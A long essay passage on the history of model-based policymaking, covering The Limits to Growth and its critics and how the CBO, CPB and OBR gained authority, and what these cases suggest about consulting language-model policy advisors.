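# What the history of model-based policymaking predicts for AI policy advisors

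## Policy models, AI advisors and the meaning of legitimacy

A policy model is a set of explicit equations or rules, usually run on a computer, that estimates a policy's effects. Governments have used such models since the mid-twentieth century for advice on budgets, natural resources, climate and epidemics. In the past few years, officials and legislators have also begun to consult AI policy advisors, which are AI systems that analyse, draft or recommend policy. Most are built on a large language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to instructions. Four kinds of policy model went through long public disputes and are the nearest thing to a precedent for these advisors: the world model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), the cost estimates of budget offices, the integrated assessment models that combine the economy, emissions and the climate in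 one calculation, and the epidemic models of the COVID-19 years.

A recent bill shows how much the two sorts of advice differ. In November 2026 the US Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which overhauls the rules for construction permits. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates the cost of bills for Congress, had given a preliminary estimate of less than $1 billion. Bureaucracy Times' *Under $1 Billion, Unless Somebody Wins a Lawsuit* (2026) objected that the estimate does not mention the Judgment Fund, the federal account that pays when the government loses in court, although developers could win such payments under the bill. Bureaucracy Times is a minor outlet and the objection may not hold up, but the critic was able to read the estimate, look for a specific item and report that it was missing.

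Suppose an American cabinet secretary asks a language model what the same bill will cost and whether the president should sign it. The model returns a page of clear prose, perhaps with a figure and even a warning about the Judgment Fund. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) describes how the model produces such a page. The software splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns them into strings of numbers. From these it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and starts again. Because of the draw, a colleague who types in the same question may get a different answer. The result is a plausible continuation of the text and may well be correct, with a better chance if the system can also search documents and run calculations. Even so,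 the secretary cannot tell from the page alone which assumptions produced the figure, or whether the page lists all of them.

### What goes into a policy model

Take an invented heating subsidy. Two million households qualify for $500 a year, analysts expect 60 percent of them to claim it, and the bill abolishes an older scheme that would otherwise cost $200 million a year. The whole model fits on two lines:

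yearly cost = (households × share claiming × payment) − cost of the old scheme

yearly cost = (2,000,000 × 0.6 × $500) − $200 million = $400 million

The household count is data. The first line is the equation. The 0.6 is a parameter, a number someone feeds into the model. The $200 million is the baseline, the assumed future without the policy, and analysts measure the policy's effect against it. The $400 million is the cost estimate, or score, which is a budget office's figure for what a bill would add to or take from the deficit.

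Some of these inputs are more certain than others. A statistical agency can count the households, and recount them if anyone doubts the figure, but analysts have to estimate the share claiming from similar schemes because nobody can observe it before the scheme starts. Analysts should show this uncertainty with a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see how much the result changes. The subsidy costs $300 million if 50 percent claim it and $600 million if 80 percent do.

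Other inputs are value judgements. The discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts reduce future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones, is partly of this kind. The formula is short:

present value = future amount ÷ (1 + rate)^years

A benefit of $1,000 that arrives in fifty years is worth about $372 today at a discount rate of 2 percent, and about $87 at 5 percent. Economists can observe market interest rates, but they cannot measure how much the living owe to people born later. Anyone who estimates the social cost of carbon, which is the money value today of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, has to take a position on that.

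A contested assumption is an input or rule on which informed people disagree, either because the evidence is thin or because the assumption rests on a value judgement. More evidence can end the first kind of disagreement but seldom the second, and CBO has designed its working rules accordingly. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) explains that the agency makes no policy recommendations because these involve "value judgments that the agency does not and should not make".

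The line is less clear than it sounds, because someone also has to choose the rules of calculation. CBO's baseline generally assumes that current laws stay in place, partly because Congress wrote that approach into law. Its conventional estimates allow for changes in behaviour, such as farmers planting different crops under a new farm policy, but hold the size of the economy fixed. A dynamic estimate also includes the bill's effect on the size of the economy. Congress directs CBO when to use one in the estimates that enforce budget rules, and no statistic could show which of these rules of calculation is correct.

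The current-law rule also means that many readers misread the baseline. A scenario is a calculation of what would follow if stated conditions held, with no claim that they will hold. A forecast is a statement of what is expected to happen. With made-up figures:

- Scenario: if Congress leaves tax law alone, the deficit in ten years will be $2 trillion.
- Forecast: the deficit in ten years will be $2 trillion.

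If Congress cuts taxes next year and the deficit reaches $3 trillion, a forecast of a smaller deficit would be wrong, but a scenario that assumed no tax cut would not have failed, because its condition was never met. This makes back-tests, which compare a model's results with what actually happened, harder to interpret, and it gives modellers an excuse that is sometimes valid. The Congressional Budget Office publishes such comparisons for its projections. Analysts can also run an ensemble of several models on the same question and compare or combine the results. This shows how much the answer depends on who built the model, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that all the builders share.

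### Credibility, legitimacy and the appeal of fixed rules

Correct calculations do not guarantee that anyone will use the result. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) asked why decision makers act on some expert advice and ignore the rest, drawing on studies of water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They attribute the difference to three factors. Salience is the relevance of advice to a choice somebody faces. For example, a farmer needs to know when rain will come as well as how much will fall. Credibility is the belief that the advice is technically sound. Legitimacy is the belief that the process was fair and considered stakeholders' values and concerns.

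They develop the distinction through a thought experiment. With one scientist and one decision maker, the difficulty is relevance. When a second scientist disagrees with the first, the decision maker also has to work out whom to believe. When a second decision maker with different interests joins them, it also begins to matter who framed the question and whose concerns were considered.

On this account, credibility and legitimacy are judgements by a particular audience, so a study can have both in one country and neither in another. Most of the audience cannot check the technical work, so they judge it "by proxy", from the procedure, who took part, or an organisation's record of being right. Cash and colleagues also hold that each attribute has a threshold, and that a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the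 United Nations body that assesses climate research, put its early effort into peer review and vetting participants. Participants from developing countries then began to question the lack of scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. Improving one attribute can also weaken another, as when involving politicians makes the questions more relevant but the answers more suspect. *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World* (Cash and Belloy, 2020) reconsiders the framework in light of digital technology and "post-truth" politics and tentatively concludes that it is still useful.

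A policy model has legitimacy in the full sense when people who dislike its result still accept that the analysts produced it fairly and that policymakers may draw on it. Acceptance by those who like the result is weaker evidence of legitimacy, because they have little reason to question the method.

A model's accuracy is separate from its legitimacy, as the heating subsidy can show. Suppose the energy ministry, which wants the scheme, predicts that it will cost $400 million but refuses to publish its spreadsheet, and the opposition dismisses the figure. An independent office publishes its method, assumes that 50 percent of households will claim, and predicts $300 million. Both parties budget on the office's figure. If 60 percent of households then claim and the scheme costs $400 million, the ministry's prediction was correct and the budget is $100 million short.

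*Trust in Numbers* (1995), by the historian Theodore Porter, examines why people would prefer the office's number. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) restates the book's argument, tracing the insistence on impersonal rules to distrust. Officials and professions can exercise discretion when their authority is secure, but they retreat to calculation by fixed rules when it is weak. In the 1920s and 1930s, American accountants argued that figures alone often mislead and that the public should rely on professional judgement. They lost to regulators who worried about investors' confidence, and had to set up their own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything to them.

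Porter's main example is cost-benefit analysis, which was developed by engineers, not economists. A 1936 law required the US Army Corps of Engineers to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before building it. Electricity companies and railroads, which disliked public dams and canals, sent people to congressional hearings to question the Corps's sampling, freight forecasts and interest rates. They rarely succeeded, but the Corps had to spell out its methods. A more serious conflict arose within the government, when the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build the same large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive awarded the project according to the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control, but the two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress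 backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade. It helped push the government towards uniform methods, which reduced each agency's freedom to plan in its own way. Porter calls the resulting authority "power grounded in a presumption of impotence", because people let economists take part in the decision only in the belief that the rules left them no room for choice.

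Porter himself points out that this belief is never quite true, because routine computation hides a good deal of judgement. And not all societies answer distrust with numbers. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's 1997 review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives the example of accountants and actuaries in Victorian England, who persuaded the government to accept informal, private understandings instead of standard methods. Ravetz also warned that people sometimes put faith in numbers just because they are numbers. He said the calculations behind the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, had no foundation in reality, though he gave no details to support the charge. Porter's argument explains why people accept a number but leaves open whether the number is any good.

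### What an AI policy advisor does

An AI policy advisor lacks both of the supports in Porter's history: it follows no published rule that leads from the inputs to the answer, and it has no professional standing like that of the Victorian actuary. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) treats such systems as a new category of advisory tool, able to analyse legislation, draft arguments and generate recommendations on demand. The study compared the reasoning of six models with the official explanatory statements for Romanian bills. It raises the concern that limits compound when a legislator short of time consults a model trained on comparatively little Romanian text, and whoever evaluates the answer has limits as well.

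Governments used other kinds of AI before language models. In *Rethinking AI for Good Governance*, Margetts (2022) grouped them into detection, prediction and simulation, with examples such as identifying suspect company filings and predicting demand for school places. Most of those systems do one set task, but officials can ask a language model any question, so they can use it in at least three ways that require different checks.

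An AI advisor can summarise evidence. The Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress, tried using AI to summarise bills and reduce a backlog, but less than 3 percent of the summaries met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). The service could measure this because someone can check a summary by reading it alongside the bill, which is slow but straightforward.

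An AI advisor can build or run a model. If a language model writes the code for something like the heating-subsidy calculation, the result is an ordinary policy model, and another analyst can inspect and rerun its equations. That is not the case when the language model itself plays the legislators, firms or voters in a simulation. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* that researchers rarely compare such simulations with documented outcomes. They assembled 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses, and had models use evidence dated before each decision to predict whether the policy would pass, whom it would affect and whether it would help or harm them. Dividing the work among several simulated agents gave worse predictions than keeping the context together and training for the task. The agents' choices also depended more on which options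 they saw than on what other agents argued. A transcript of such a simulation may therefore read like a negotiation but be weak evidence of how a real one would go.

An AI advisor can also recommend a choice, which CBO refuses to do. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which language models turn the conclusions of reports into recommendations for agencies, and it reports promising results. A recommendation requires a value judgement, which in a language model comes from the training text and the later stage in which developers adjust the system towards human preferences. Like policy models, language models have parameters, but these are numbers set during training. Large models have hundreds of billions of them, and none is a discount rate that a critic could find and change before rerunning the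 model.

The cabinet secretary combined the uses by asking for a cost and a decision on the permitting bill in one sentence, and the reply would give both in the same even tone.

### Four questions for every case

Four questions let us compare a budget office with an epidemic model or a chatbot. The first is who chose the assumptions. On the Kings River, each agency chose its own, and the agencies quarrelled mostly over those choices. With a language model, the developer, the writers of the training text and the official who worded the question share the choice.

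Whether anyone can check the work depends on their skill, data and motive as well as on publication. The railroads and electricity companies had a strong motive, and they got more explanation out of the Corps than friendly congressmen ever had.

CBO's estimates are advisory, and Congress may use them to enforce its budget rules but does not have to. When an estimate is harder to ignore, its opponents have more reason to attack the assumptions behind it.

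The last question is what happened after an error. Analysts may correct the model, officials may stop using it, or a politician may blame it because doing so is convenient. Margetts recalls that the British prime minister blamed the failure of the 2020 examination grades on a "mutant algorithm", which was a statistical procedure that people had designed and approved. Fourie and colleagues want a named person to answer for every decision to which a language model contributes, without being able to pass the responsibility to the model.

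Four famous cases cannot establish a statistical law. They became famous because people fought over them, so they leave out the models that officials used without dispute or quietly dropped. Four would be too few even if they had been drawn at random. A pattern that holds in only 47 percent of all cases would still appear in all four about one time in twenty, since 0.47 to the fourth power is roughly 0.05. The cases are also not independent, because at least one prominent critic of an early model went on to build a later one. A case can still show how an input was chosen, how people disputed it, and how the group willing to accept the model's number changed. Whether the same sequence can occur with an AI advisor depends on the particular institutions and systems involved.

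## The Limits to Growth and its critics, from 1970

The earliest of the four disputes began outside government. In April 1968 Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrial manager affiliated with Fiat and Olivetti, brought together thirty scientists, economists, industrialists and civil servants in Rome to discuss the world's long-term future. They became the Club of Rome, an informal association whose members held no public office. Peccei thought that poverty, pollution and population growth were a single problem and that existing institutions dealt with each separately. The club wanted a method for studying them together.

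It found one in June 1970, when Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spoke at its meeting in Bern. Forrester had designed air-defence systems, then applied feedback engineering to companies and later to cities, a method he called system dynamics. *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012) reports that he sketched a model of the world on the flight home and had a working prototype within weeks. Club members spent ten days at MIT that July studying it. They then set up a one-year research programme there with $250,000 from the Volkswagen Foundation, according to *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976).

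Forrester's former student Dennis Meadows directed the programme. Forrester continued separately with his own version, World2, and published it in *World Dynamics* (1971). Meadows's team of seventeen built a larger version, World3, and *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) described its results for the general public. The club had chosen the question and this small university team chose the assumptions, with no government taking part in either choice.

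### How World3 works

World3 covers population, industrial capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. Its basic elements are stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the number of people alive, and a flow adds to the stock or drains it. At each step the computer calculates:

new stock = old stock + length of step × (inflow − outflow)

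If a world of 3.5 billion people has 120 million births and 50 million deaths in a year (made-up figures), it will have 3.57 billion people a year later. The computer uses the new stocks to calculate the next flows, and repeats this until it reaches 2100.

Because stocks determine flows and flows change stocks, the model contains feedback loops. A larger population has more children, which makes it larger still, and this self-reinforcing loop produces exponential growth. Another loop slows this growth, because when more people share the same harvest, each gets less food and more of them die. Capital has a similar pair of loops, since factories make the machines for new factories while old machines wear out.

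Other loops connect the sectors. Industry supplies farms with tractors and fertiliser. Industry and farming both pollute, and pollution reduces harvests and shortens lives. Industrial output also uses up nonrenewable resources, a stock with no inflow. As that stock shrinks, mining the same amount takes more capital.

Delays allow a quantity to pass its limit before anything pushes it back. The team illustrated this with a separate model of the insecticide DDT. In that model, if the world phased out DDT gradually between 1970 and 2000, the amount in fish would keep rising for more than ten years and return to its 1970 level only in 1995. In World3, rising incomes lead to smaller families only after a lag that may last a generation or two.

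American Scientist counts about 150 equations in World3, of which only 12 update stocks and 21 set flows. The modellers had little freedom in these because, for example, births and deaths must account for every change in population. They had far more freedom in the remaining equations, which describe how one part of the world influences another. Life expectancy, for example, depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding. The team multiplied the four effects and kept the result between 20 and 80 years. They could as easily have added the effects, and the results might have been very different. The model also contains more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values.

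The team had almost no data for some of these influences. Meadows and colleagues assumed that ten times the 1970 level of pollution would hardly affect how long people live, and that a hundred times would affect it greatly. They tried several curves, found that the model's overall pattern hardly changed, and kept the curve they thought most likely. They argued more generally that the structure of the loops matters more than the exact numbers. Someone who throws a ball into the air, for example, knows that it will slow down, stop and fall, without knowing how high it will go.

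### From growth to collapse

In the standard run, the team assumed the world would go on working as it had since 1900. Population in the model rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, close to the historical figures, and about 95 percent of the resources are still in the ground. Industry keeps growing exponentially and depletes them quickly. Mining then takes more and more capital, leaving less for new factories, until investment no longer covers wear and tear and industry shrinks. Farms and hospitals decline too, because they have come to depend on industrial fertiliser, energy and equipment. Population keeps rising for a time because of the delays, then falls as hunger and poor medical care push up the death rate. The team called this pattern overshoot and collapse.

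To check whether the collapse came from underestimating resources, the team doubled their initial figure of 250 years of supply at the 1970 rate of use. In the model, industry then grew for some years longer and produced more pollution than the environment could absorb. Pollution and food shortages raised the death rate, and the extra resources were largely used up as well. When the team also assumed that recycling would cut the need for new raw materials to a quarter, pollution again ended growth. When they cut pollution to a quarter too, food ran short. They found no set of technical improvements that kept growth going beyond 2100. The model avoided collapse only in runs where people deliberately stopped the growth of population and capital.

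A formula in the book explains why extra resources help so little. Let s be the number of years that known reserves of a mineral would last at today's rate of use, and r the yearly growth in use. Total use over T years, measured in years of present use, is (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ r. The reserves run out when this equals s, which gives:

T = ln(rs + 1) ÷ r

Known reserves of chromium would have lasted 420 years at constant use, but use was growing by 2.6 percent a year:

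T = ln(0.026 × 420 + 1) ÷ 0.026 = ln(11.92) ÷ 0.026 ≈ 95 years

With five times the reserves, s is 2,100:

T = ln(0.026 × 2,100 + 1) ÷ 0.026 = ln(55.6) ÷ 0.026 ≈ 154 years

At that growth rate, the world's chromium use doubles every 27 years, so quadrupling the gain in reserves would not quadruple the extra time.

The same calculation gave 9 years for gold, 20 for petroleum and 21 for copper. These were scenarios that assumed fixed reserves and steadily growing use, though people have often cited such figures as failed predictions. Reserves did not stay fixed, because companies kept finding new deposits. Meadows and colleagues warned that prices, substitutes and better mining would change the outcome. A more detailed model that included these gave about 125 years for a mineral like chromium.

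The modellers were less careful elsewhere. They wrote that the graphs were not exact predictions, but also that without major change growth would "certainly stop within the next century". That condition makes this a scenario too, but "certainly" is a strong word for a model built on so many guesses. American Scientist also points out that the modellers offered their results as a guide to public policy, whatever they called them.

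### A bestseller without its equations

Potomac Associates, a new Washington research organisation that handled the book, hired a public relations firm. On 2 March 1972 Meadows presented the findings to 250 guests at the Smithsonian Institution. Hecox describes the reactions: politicians expressed concern but endorsed only further study, environmentalists welcomed the evidence, and economists dismissed the work as a new version of Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that population tends to outgrow food. Very few of them had read the book carefully. A month later Passell, Roberts and Ross (1972) quoted the columnist Anthony Lewis in *The Limits to Growth*, their hostile review for the New York Times. Lewis considered the book "likely to be one of the most important documents of our age".

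Even a careful reader could not have checked the model. Meadows and colleagues had said that one advantage of formal models is that every assumption is "open to inspection and criticism by all", but they left the full equations and data to a technical report. They said the report would be out shortly, then took more than two and a half years to release it. In the meantime, a few groups of critics received drafts, while everyone else had to judge World3 from a popular summary.

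In Hecox's account, the team lost part of its scientific audience because of the delay in publishing the model's equations. Specialists suspected that the team wanted publicity without scrutiny. The team never publicly explained the delay, so it could not easily answer the charge that it was revising the model to head off criticism. Hecox gives no evidence that it made such revisions. The delay also hurt the public debate, because newspapers had largely stopped reviewing the book by mid-1972, two years before most people could have examined the equations.

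Forrester, by contrast, had printed his whole model in *World Dynamics*. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed, although Hecox considers its structure and conclusions essentially the same as those of *The Limits to Growth*. The Meadows team had a serious reason to publish early, since governments were making long-term decisions every day and would otherwise rely on intuition. But that was an equally good reason to release the draft equations with the popular book in 1972.

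### What the Sussex group changed

The most thorough criticism came from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex. Dennis and Donella Meadows visited the unit in July 1972 and gave its researchers the technical drafts. Within a year the group had published a book of fourteen critical chapters, which was soon reprinted abroad as *Models of Doom* with a reply by the MIT team. MacNeil (2025) reconstructs the exchange from these texts in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*.

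In their later article *Malthus in, Malthus out?*, contributors Julien and Freeman (1974) summarised the work on industrial capital. They reported that changes to the capital and resource sectors affected the results more than changes elsewhere, and that both sectors had weak foundations. The MIT team had assumed, from figures for a single year, that industrial equipment lasts 14 years on average. When the team tried 21 years, the world in the model collapsed in 1970. Since no such collapse had happened, the team concluded that 14 was probably right.

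This parameter matters so much because its effect compounds. Equipment that lasts 14 years loses about 7.1 percent of its value each year, and equipment that lasts 21 years loses about 4.8 percent, so the longer life adds about 2.4 percentage points to the yearly growth of capital. Over the seventy years from 1900, before other parts of the model react, that makes the stock of capital about five times as large as it would be with the shorter life.

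Both sides could claim support from this result. With the new number, the simulation still ended in collapse, as the MIT team would have expected from the model's structure. But the date of the collapse moved by decades, and a government needs to know whether it has ten years or a hundred.

The Sussex researchers then changed several sectors at once. They assumed that technology would open up ocean resources, that goods would last longer, and that recycling, pollution control and food production would all increase. In this run, population keeps growing until at least 2150. Christopher Freeman, one of the editors, wrote that continuous technical progress in every sector would postpone the catastrophes indefinitely. The group presented such runs as tests of the model, not as forecasts.

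The chromium formula shows the effect of continuous progress. If use would otherwise grow by 2.6 percent a year, but better techniques reduce the ore needed for each product by 1 percent a year, ore use grows by about 1.6 percent and the known reserves last about 128 years instead of 95. If techniques improve by 2.6 percent a year, ore use stays constant and the reserves last 420 years. At about 2.9 percent, ore use shrinks fast enough that they never run out. Assuming steady yearly improvement can therefore remove a limit that one large improvement would only delay.

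The MIT team recognized this in the reply that MacNeil quotes, remarking that adding "exponential technologies" to the model naturally makes exponential growth possible. They denied having left technology out. World3 already included improvements in health care, birth control and farming, along with the discovery and substitution of resources, and users could switch on recycling or pollution control from a chosen year. But the team regarded technology as "socially determined, discontinuous, infinitely varied, and delayed", so they refused to let it solve problems automatically and at no cost.

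Nobody in 1973 could measure how fast technology would improve over the following century. Julien and Freeman chose their title to suggest that the MIT team's pessimistic results came from pessimistic assumptions. Their own group's run has the same weakness, because its optimistic result came from optimistic assumptions. But it does show that collapse depended on the assumptions about technology, a dependence that the confident wording of *The Limits to Growth* had obscured.

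Critics also objected to what World3 lumped together or omitted. It had only one kind of pollution, although pesticides and reactor waste behave differently. It also had no explicit prices, although a rising price may lead people to save a scarce material before it runs out. The MIT team replied that the model represented people's response to scarcity directly and did not need prices as an intermediate step. Hecox cites a contemporary critic who counted falling fertility in 56 of the 66 countries with accurate data. In World3, fertility depended mainly on economic conditions, so a poor country could do little to reduce it through a vigorous family-planning programme.

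One of the Sussex tests was less convincing. The researchers ran Forrester's model backwards and found more people in 1880 than were alive in the 1970s. Meadows answered that the exercise was meaningless because reversing time also reverses causes, so that deaths would add to the population. His critics insisted that a model without random elements could pass such a test. But a model that runs sensibly forwards can still fail it if different starting points lead to nearly the same result. A bath ends up empty whether it started half full or full, so nobody can work out the starting level from the empty bath. In a model with similar processes, a tiny error in the present can become an enormous one in the past.

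The Sussex group agreed that some physical limits exist, and Marie Jahoda, who chaired the project, warned readers that the model's faults were no reason to relax.

### Nordhaus and Forrester

The economist William Nordhaus, who later built a climate-economy model, published "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data" in December 1973. The paper mainly criticized Forrester's World2, though critics of *The Limits to Growth* often cite it. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not drawn a single relationship from actual data or empirical studies. Because Forrester had printed his equations, Nordhaus could compare them with evidence one at a time.

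In his reading of World2, population growth speeds up as living standards rise, whereas international figures show slower growth in rich countries. He also found that the model had no technical progress and no way for industry to replace a scarce resource with capital or another material. When he changed the assumptions about population, technology or substitution, the model's behaviour changed dramatically. In a passage that MacNeil quotes, he wrote that without an accurate model, the main result was "a spurious and misleading precision".

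In 1974 Forrester and two colleagues replied, accusing Nordhaus of misunderstanding the model and misusing the data. An equation in World2 gives the effect of one influence on births while food, crowding and pollution stay the same, but all of these differ between rich and poor countries. They argued that the effects have to be combined before they are compared with data from different countries, and that the complete model was then consistent with the data. They also objected that Nordhaus had used methods for static systems to analyse a system that changes over time.

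The point about combined effects is fair and weakens the population argument, but it neither provides the missing evidence for the individual equations nor justifies leaving technical progress out of a model that covers two centuries. Forrester had already defended the model more broadly in *World Dynamics*, where he said he had more confidence in it than in any other available to him and invited people with a better one to present it "in the same explicit detail". That is a reasonable demand to make of a critic who relies on intuition, but even the most explicit model available can be too weak to justify a policy.

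### Later comparisons with data

Researchers can now compare the runs with what happened. Some of the simple projections in *The Limits to Growth* were clearly off. MacNeil notes that the book projected 7 billion people shortly after 2000, when there were about 6.3 billion. Comparisons with World3 as a whole are more interesting.

Turner (2008), of the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the original scenarios. The data were close to the standard run and further from the scenarios in which technology or deliberate policy stabilises the world. But population and industry are still growing in 2000 in the standard run, so the comparison supports the model's account of growth without testing the collapse that comes later. Extending the trends of 1970 might have matched much of the data as well.

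Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, summarised a newer comparison that used a version of World3 recalibrated in 1992 and extended in 2004. She chose four scenarios:

- business as usual, the descendant of the standard run
- business as usual with doubled resources
- comprehensive technology
- a stabilised world, with deliberate limits on population and industrial growth.

For each variable she compared both the level and the rate of change with the data. Turner's best match had been business as usual, but the two closest scenarios were now doubled resources and comprehensive technology. In both, growth in industry and food production stops within roughly a decade or two of 2020. Pollution then causes a collapse in the doubled resources scenario, while the decline in the comprehensive technology scenario is milder. The scenarios had only begun to diverge by about 2020, so the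 data could not show which was more likely. Both researchers also had to use proxies for quantities that nobody measures directly, such as atmospheric carbon dioxide for the model's single stock of pollution.

*Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), by Arjuna Nebel and co-authors, used a computer to adjust World3's parameters repeatedly until the output matched the historical data as closely as possible. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, but most peaks are higher and come a few years later than in the original business-as-usual run. One of the parameters that changed most was the lifetime of industrial capital, which the Sussex group had questioned fifty years earlier.

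This answers the complaint that the collapse came only from poor numbers, but not the complaints about structure, because the recalibrated model has the same equations and the same treatment of technology. The choice of parameters also still matters. The Foresight Institute's *acolytes of neo-Malthusian apocalypticism*, a polemical post against Turner's conclusions, argues that changing just three parameters by 10 percent prevents the collapse. That can be true even if Nebel and his co-authors are right, since several sets of parameters may fit a period of growth about equally well but lead to different futures. Data from the 2020s and 2030s will be a much harder test, because industrial output in the model is supposed to start falling in those years.

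### Public influence without official standing

*The Limits to Growth* sold about 10 million copies in some thirty languages. *Towards The Limits to Growth?* (Seefried, 2011) shows that the book's title became a common expression for the sense of crisis in the 1970s, especially after oil prices rose sharply in 1973. Sicco Mansholt of the European Commission quoted the book at length in the spring of 1972. Forrester told a committee of the US Congress that curtailing investment in industry and food production would slow population growth.

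Yet no government office had to use World3 or explain why it did not. A minister could praise the book without changing any policy. Hecox, writing four years after the book was published, saw no significant effort to study or design solutions to the long-term problems it described. Mansholt and the congressional audience that heard Forrester could easily ignore the advice, because it was painful and came from a disputed private model.

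Many of the people whom zero growth would have hurt also did not see the model as legitimate. Critics in poorer countries saw zero growth as a demand by the well-off that the poor stay poor. Researchers at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina began work on a rival model based on everyone's need for food, housing and education. These critics objected to the project's goals and to who had set them, so more data on chromium or pollution would not have satisfied them.

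The Club of Rome tried to fix some of the technical faults. Its second report, *Mankind at the Turning Point* (1974), divided the world into ten regions and let policymakers try different strategies. The authors deliberately avoided the kind of publicity the first report had received, and according to Hecox the report was largely ignored. Other researchers had great difficulty reproducing its results because the program was tied to a particular computer.

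World3 eventually became easy to check. A columnist at American Scientist translated the published program line by line to run in a web browser. He agreed that exponential growth cannot continue for ever, but judged the model "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument". No institution was responsible for acting on such findings. The original authors changed the model only slightly in their 1992 and 2004 updates, and outsiders made the later comparisons on their own initiative.

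Some of the critics had more success with official bodies. Freeman had considerable influence on how the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an association of mostly rich countries, measures research and innovation. MacNeil argues that the Sussex group carried its demand for precise data and its faith in technology from this dispute into innovation policy. His evidence is mainly a close reading of the group's publications, so it supports the similarity between the ideas better than it establishes how far the dispute caused the later policies. The wider argument about growth continues, mostly without relying on World3. According to the newsletter writer eoinaldo in *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, the economists Thomas Piketty and Joseph Stiglitz signed a newspaper article in 2026 that called growth a "doomed strategy", while Philippe Aghion and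 Simon Johnson blamed Europe's relative decline on too little innovation.

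## How budget offices gained authority, from 1945

No official ever had to respond to World3. Budget offices start from a stronger position, because governments and parliaments set them up and give their figures a role in the yearly budget. The oldest of the three offices compared here is the Dutch Central Planning Bureau (CPB), which the economist Jan Tinbergen led from its start in 1945. Tinbergen had built one of the first mathematical models of a national economy in 1936. The bureau forecasts the economy and analyses policy but, despite its name, does not draw up plans.

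The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) grew out of a dispute between Congress and the White House. By the early 1970s the president's staff produced the budget estimates, and members of Congress who doubted them had nobody of their own to ask. President Nixon then refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated, and Congress responded with the Budget Act of 1974, which created CBO. Its first director, the economist Alice Rivlin, recalls in Brookings' *40th Anniversary of the Congressional Budget Office* that the House and the Senate wanted different directors and were deadlocked for months, until a scandal brought down a powerful House committee chairman and opened the way to a compromise.

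The British Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) was set up in 2010. Until then the Treasury had made the official forecasts, and the chancellor of the exchequer, the finance minister, had made the final decisions on them. George Osborne, the incoming chancellor, argued that his predecessors had been tempted to adjust the forecast to suit the budget, and he gave the job of forecasting to outsiders. Parliament established the office in law in 2011.

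| | CPB | CBO | OBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head? | The government, through the Ministry of Economic Affairs | The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, on the advice of the two Budget Committees | The chancellor, with the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee |
| Who may ask for work? | Ministers, parliament, political parties, unions and employers' federations | Congressional committees first, individual members when time allows | The chancellor commissions the forecasts; opposition parties cannot order costings |
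| Must anyone use the numbers? | The cabinet builds its budget on the forecasts, and EU law requires an independent one; parties may ignore the manifesto costings | No, though Congress may use them to enforce its budget rules | The government normally adopts the forecasts, but may disagree if it tells Parliament why |

The Dutch bureau has the weakest formal protection because it belongs to a ministry, yet opposition parties bring it their plans. They could hardly do so in Britain, where the law bars the OBR from examining any policies but the government's. When Labour wanted the office to check its manifesto for the 2015 election, the government refused.

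The OBR can judge whether the government is on course to meet its own fiscal targets, a power CBO lacks. Philip Joyce, a professor of public policy who worked at CBO in the early 1990s and later wrote its history, warned in *The Role of the Congressional Budget Office in a Modern Congress* (2021) that pressing Congress to act on the debt could endanger CBO's nonpartisan standing.

### From bill text to a single figure

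The law requires CBO to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee of the House or Senate approves, and the agency publishes about a thousand estimates a year. The work often starts much earlier, when committee staff send CBO a draft. CBO's analysts reply with a confidential preliminary figure, and the staff change the draft and ask again.

Analysts base the formal estimate on the bill's text as it stands, whatever its sponsors say they meant and however Congress might amend it later. They still have to interpret the text. *CBO Explains Common Sources of Uncertainty in Cost Estimates for Legislation* (CBO 2025) describes a 2019 bill that directed the Department of Education to study the physical condition of all American public schools. The department could have sent inspectors across the country or, at lower cost, surveyed a sample. After consulting experts, the analysts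 assumed that it would combine existing data with a survey and some inspections. In another case, the Indian Health Service thought that a bill could require it to provide far more care to prisoners. CBO concluded that the bill only clarified which prisoners the service's clinics had to treat, and found no significant cost.

Analysts then compare what they project would happen under the bill with the baseline. The estimate is the difference between these two projections, both of which are uncertain. Analysts also have to predict how people will respond to the bill. For example, a 2020 bill proposed giving members of the armed forces longer to decide whether to pay into an education benefit. The analysts had little data and assumed that 75 percent would join.

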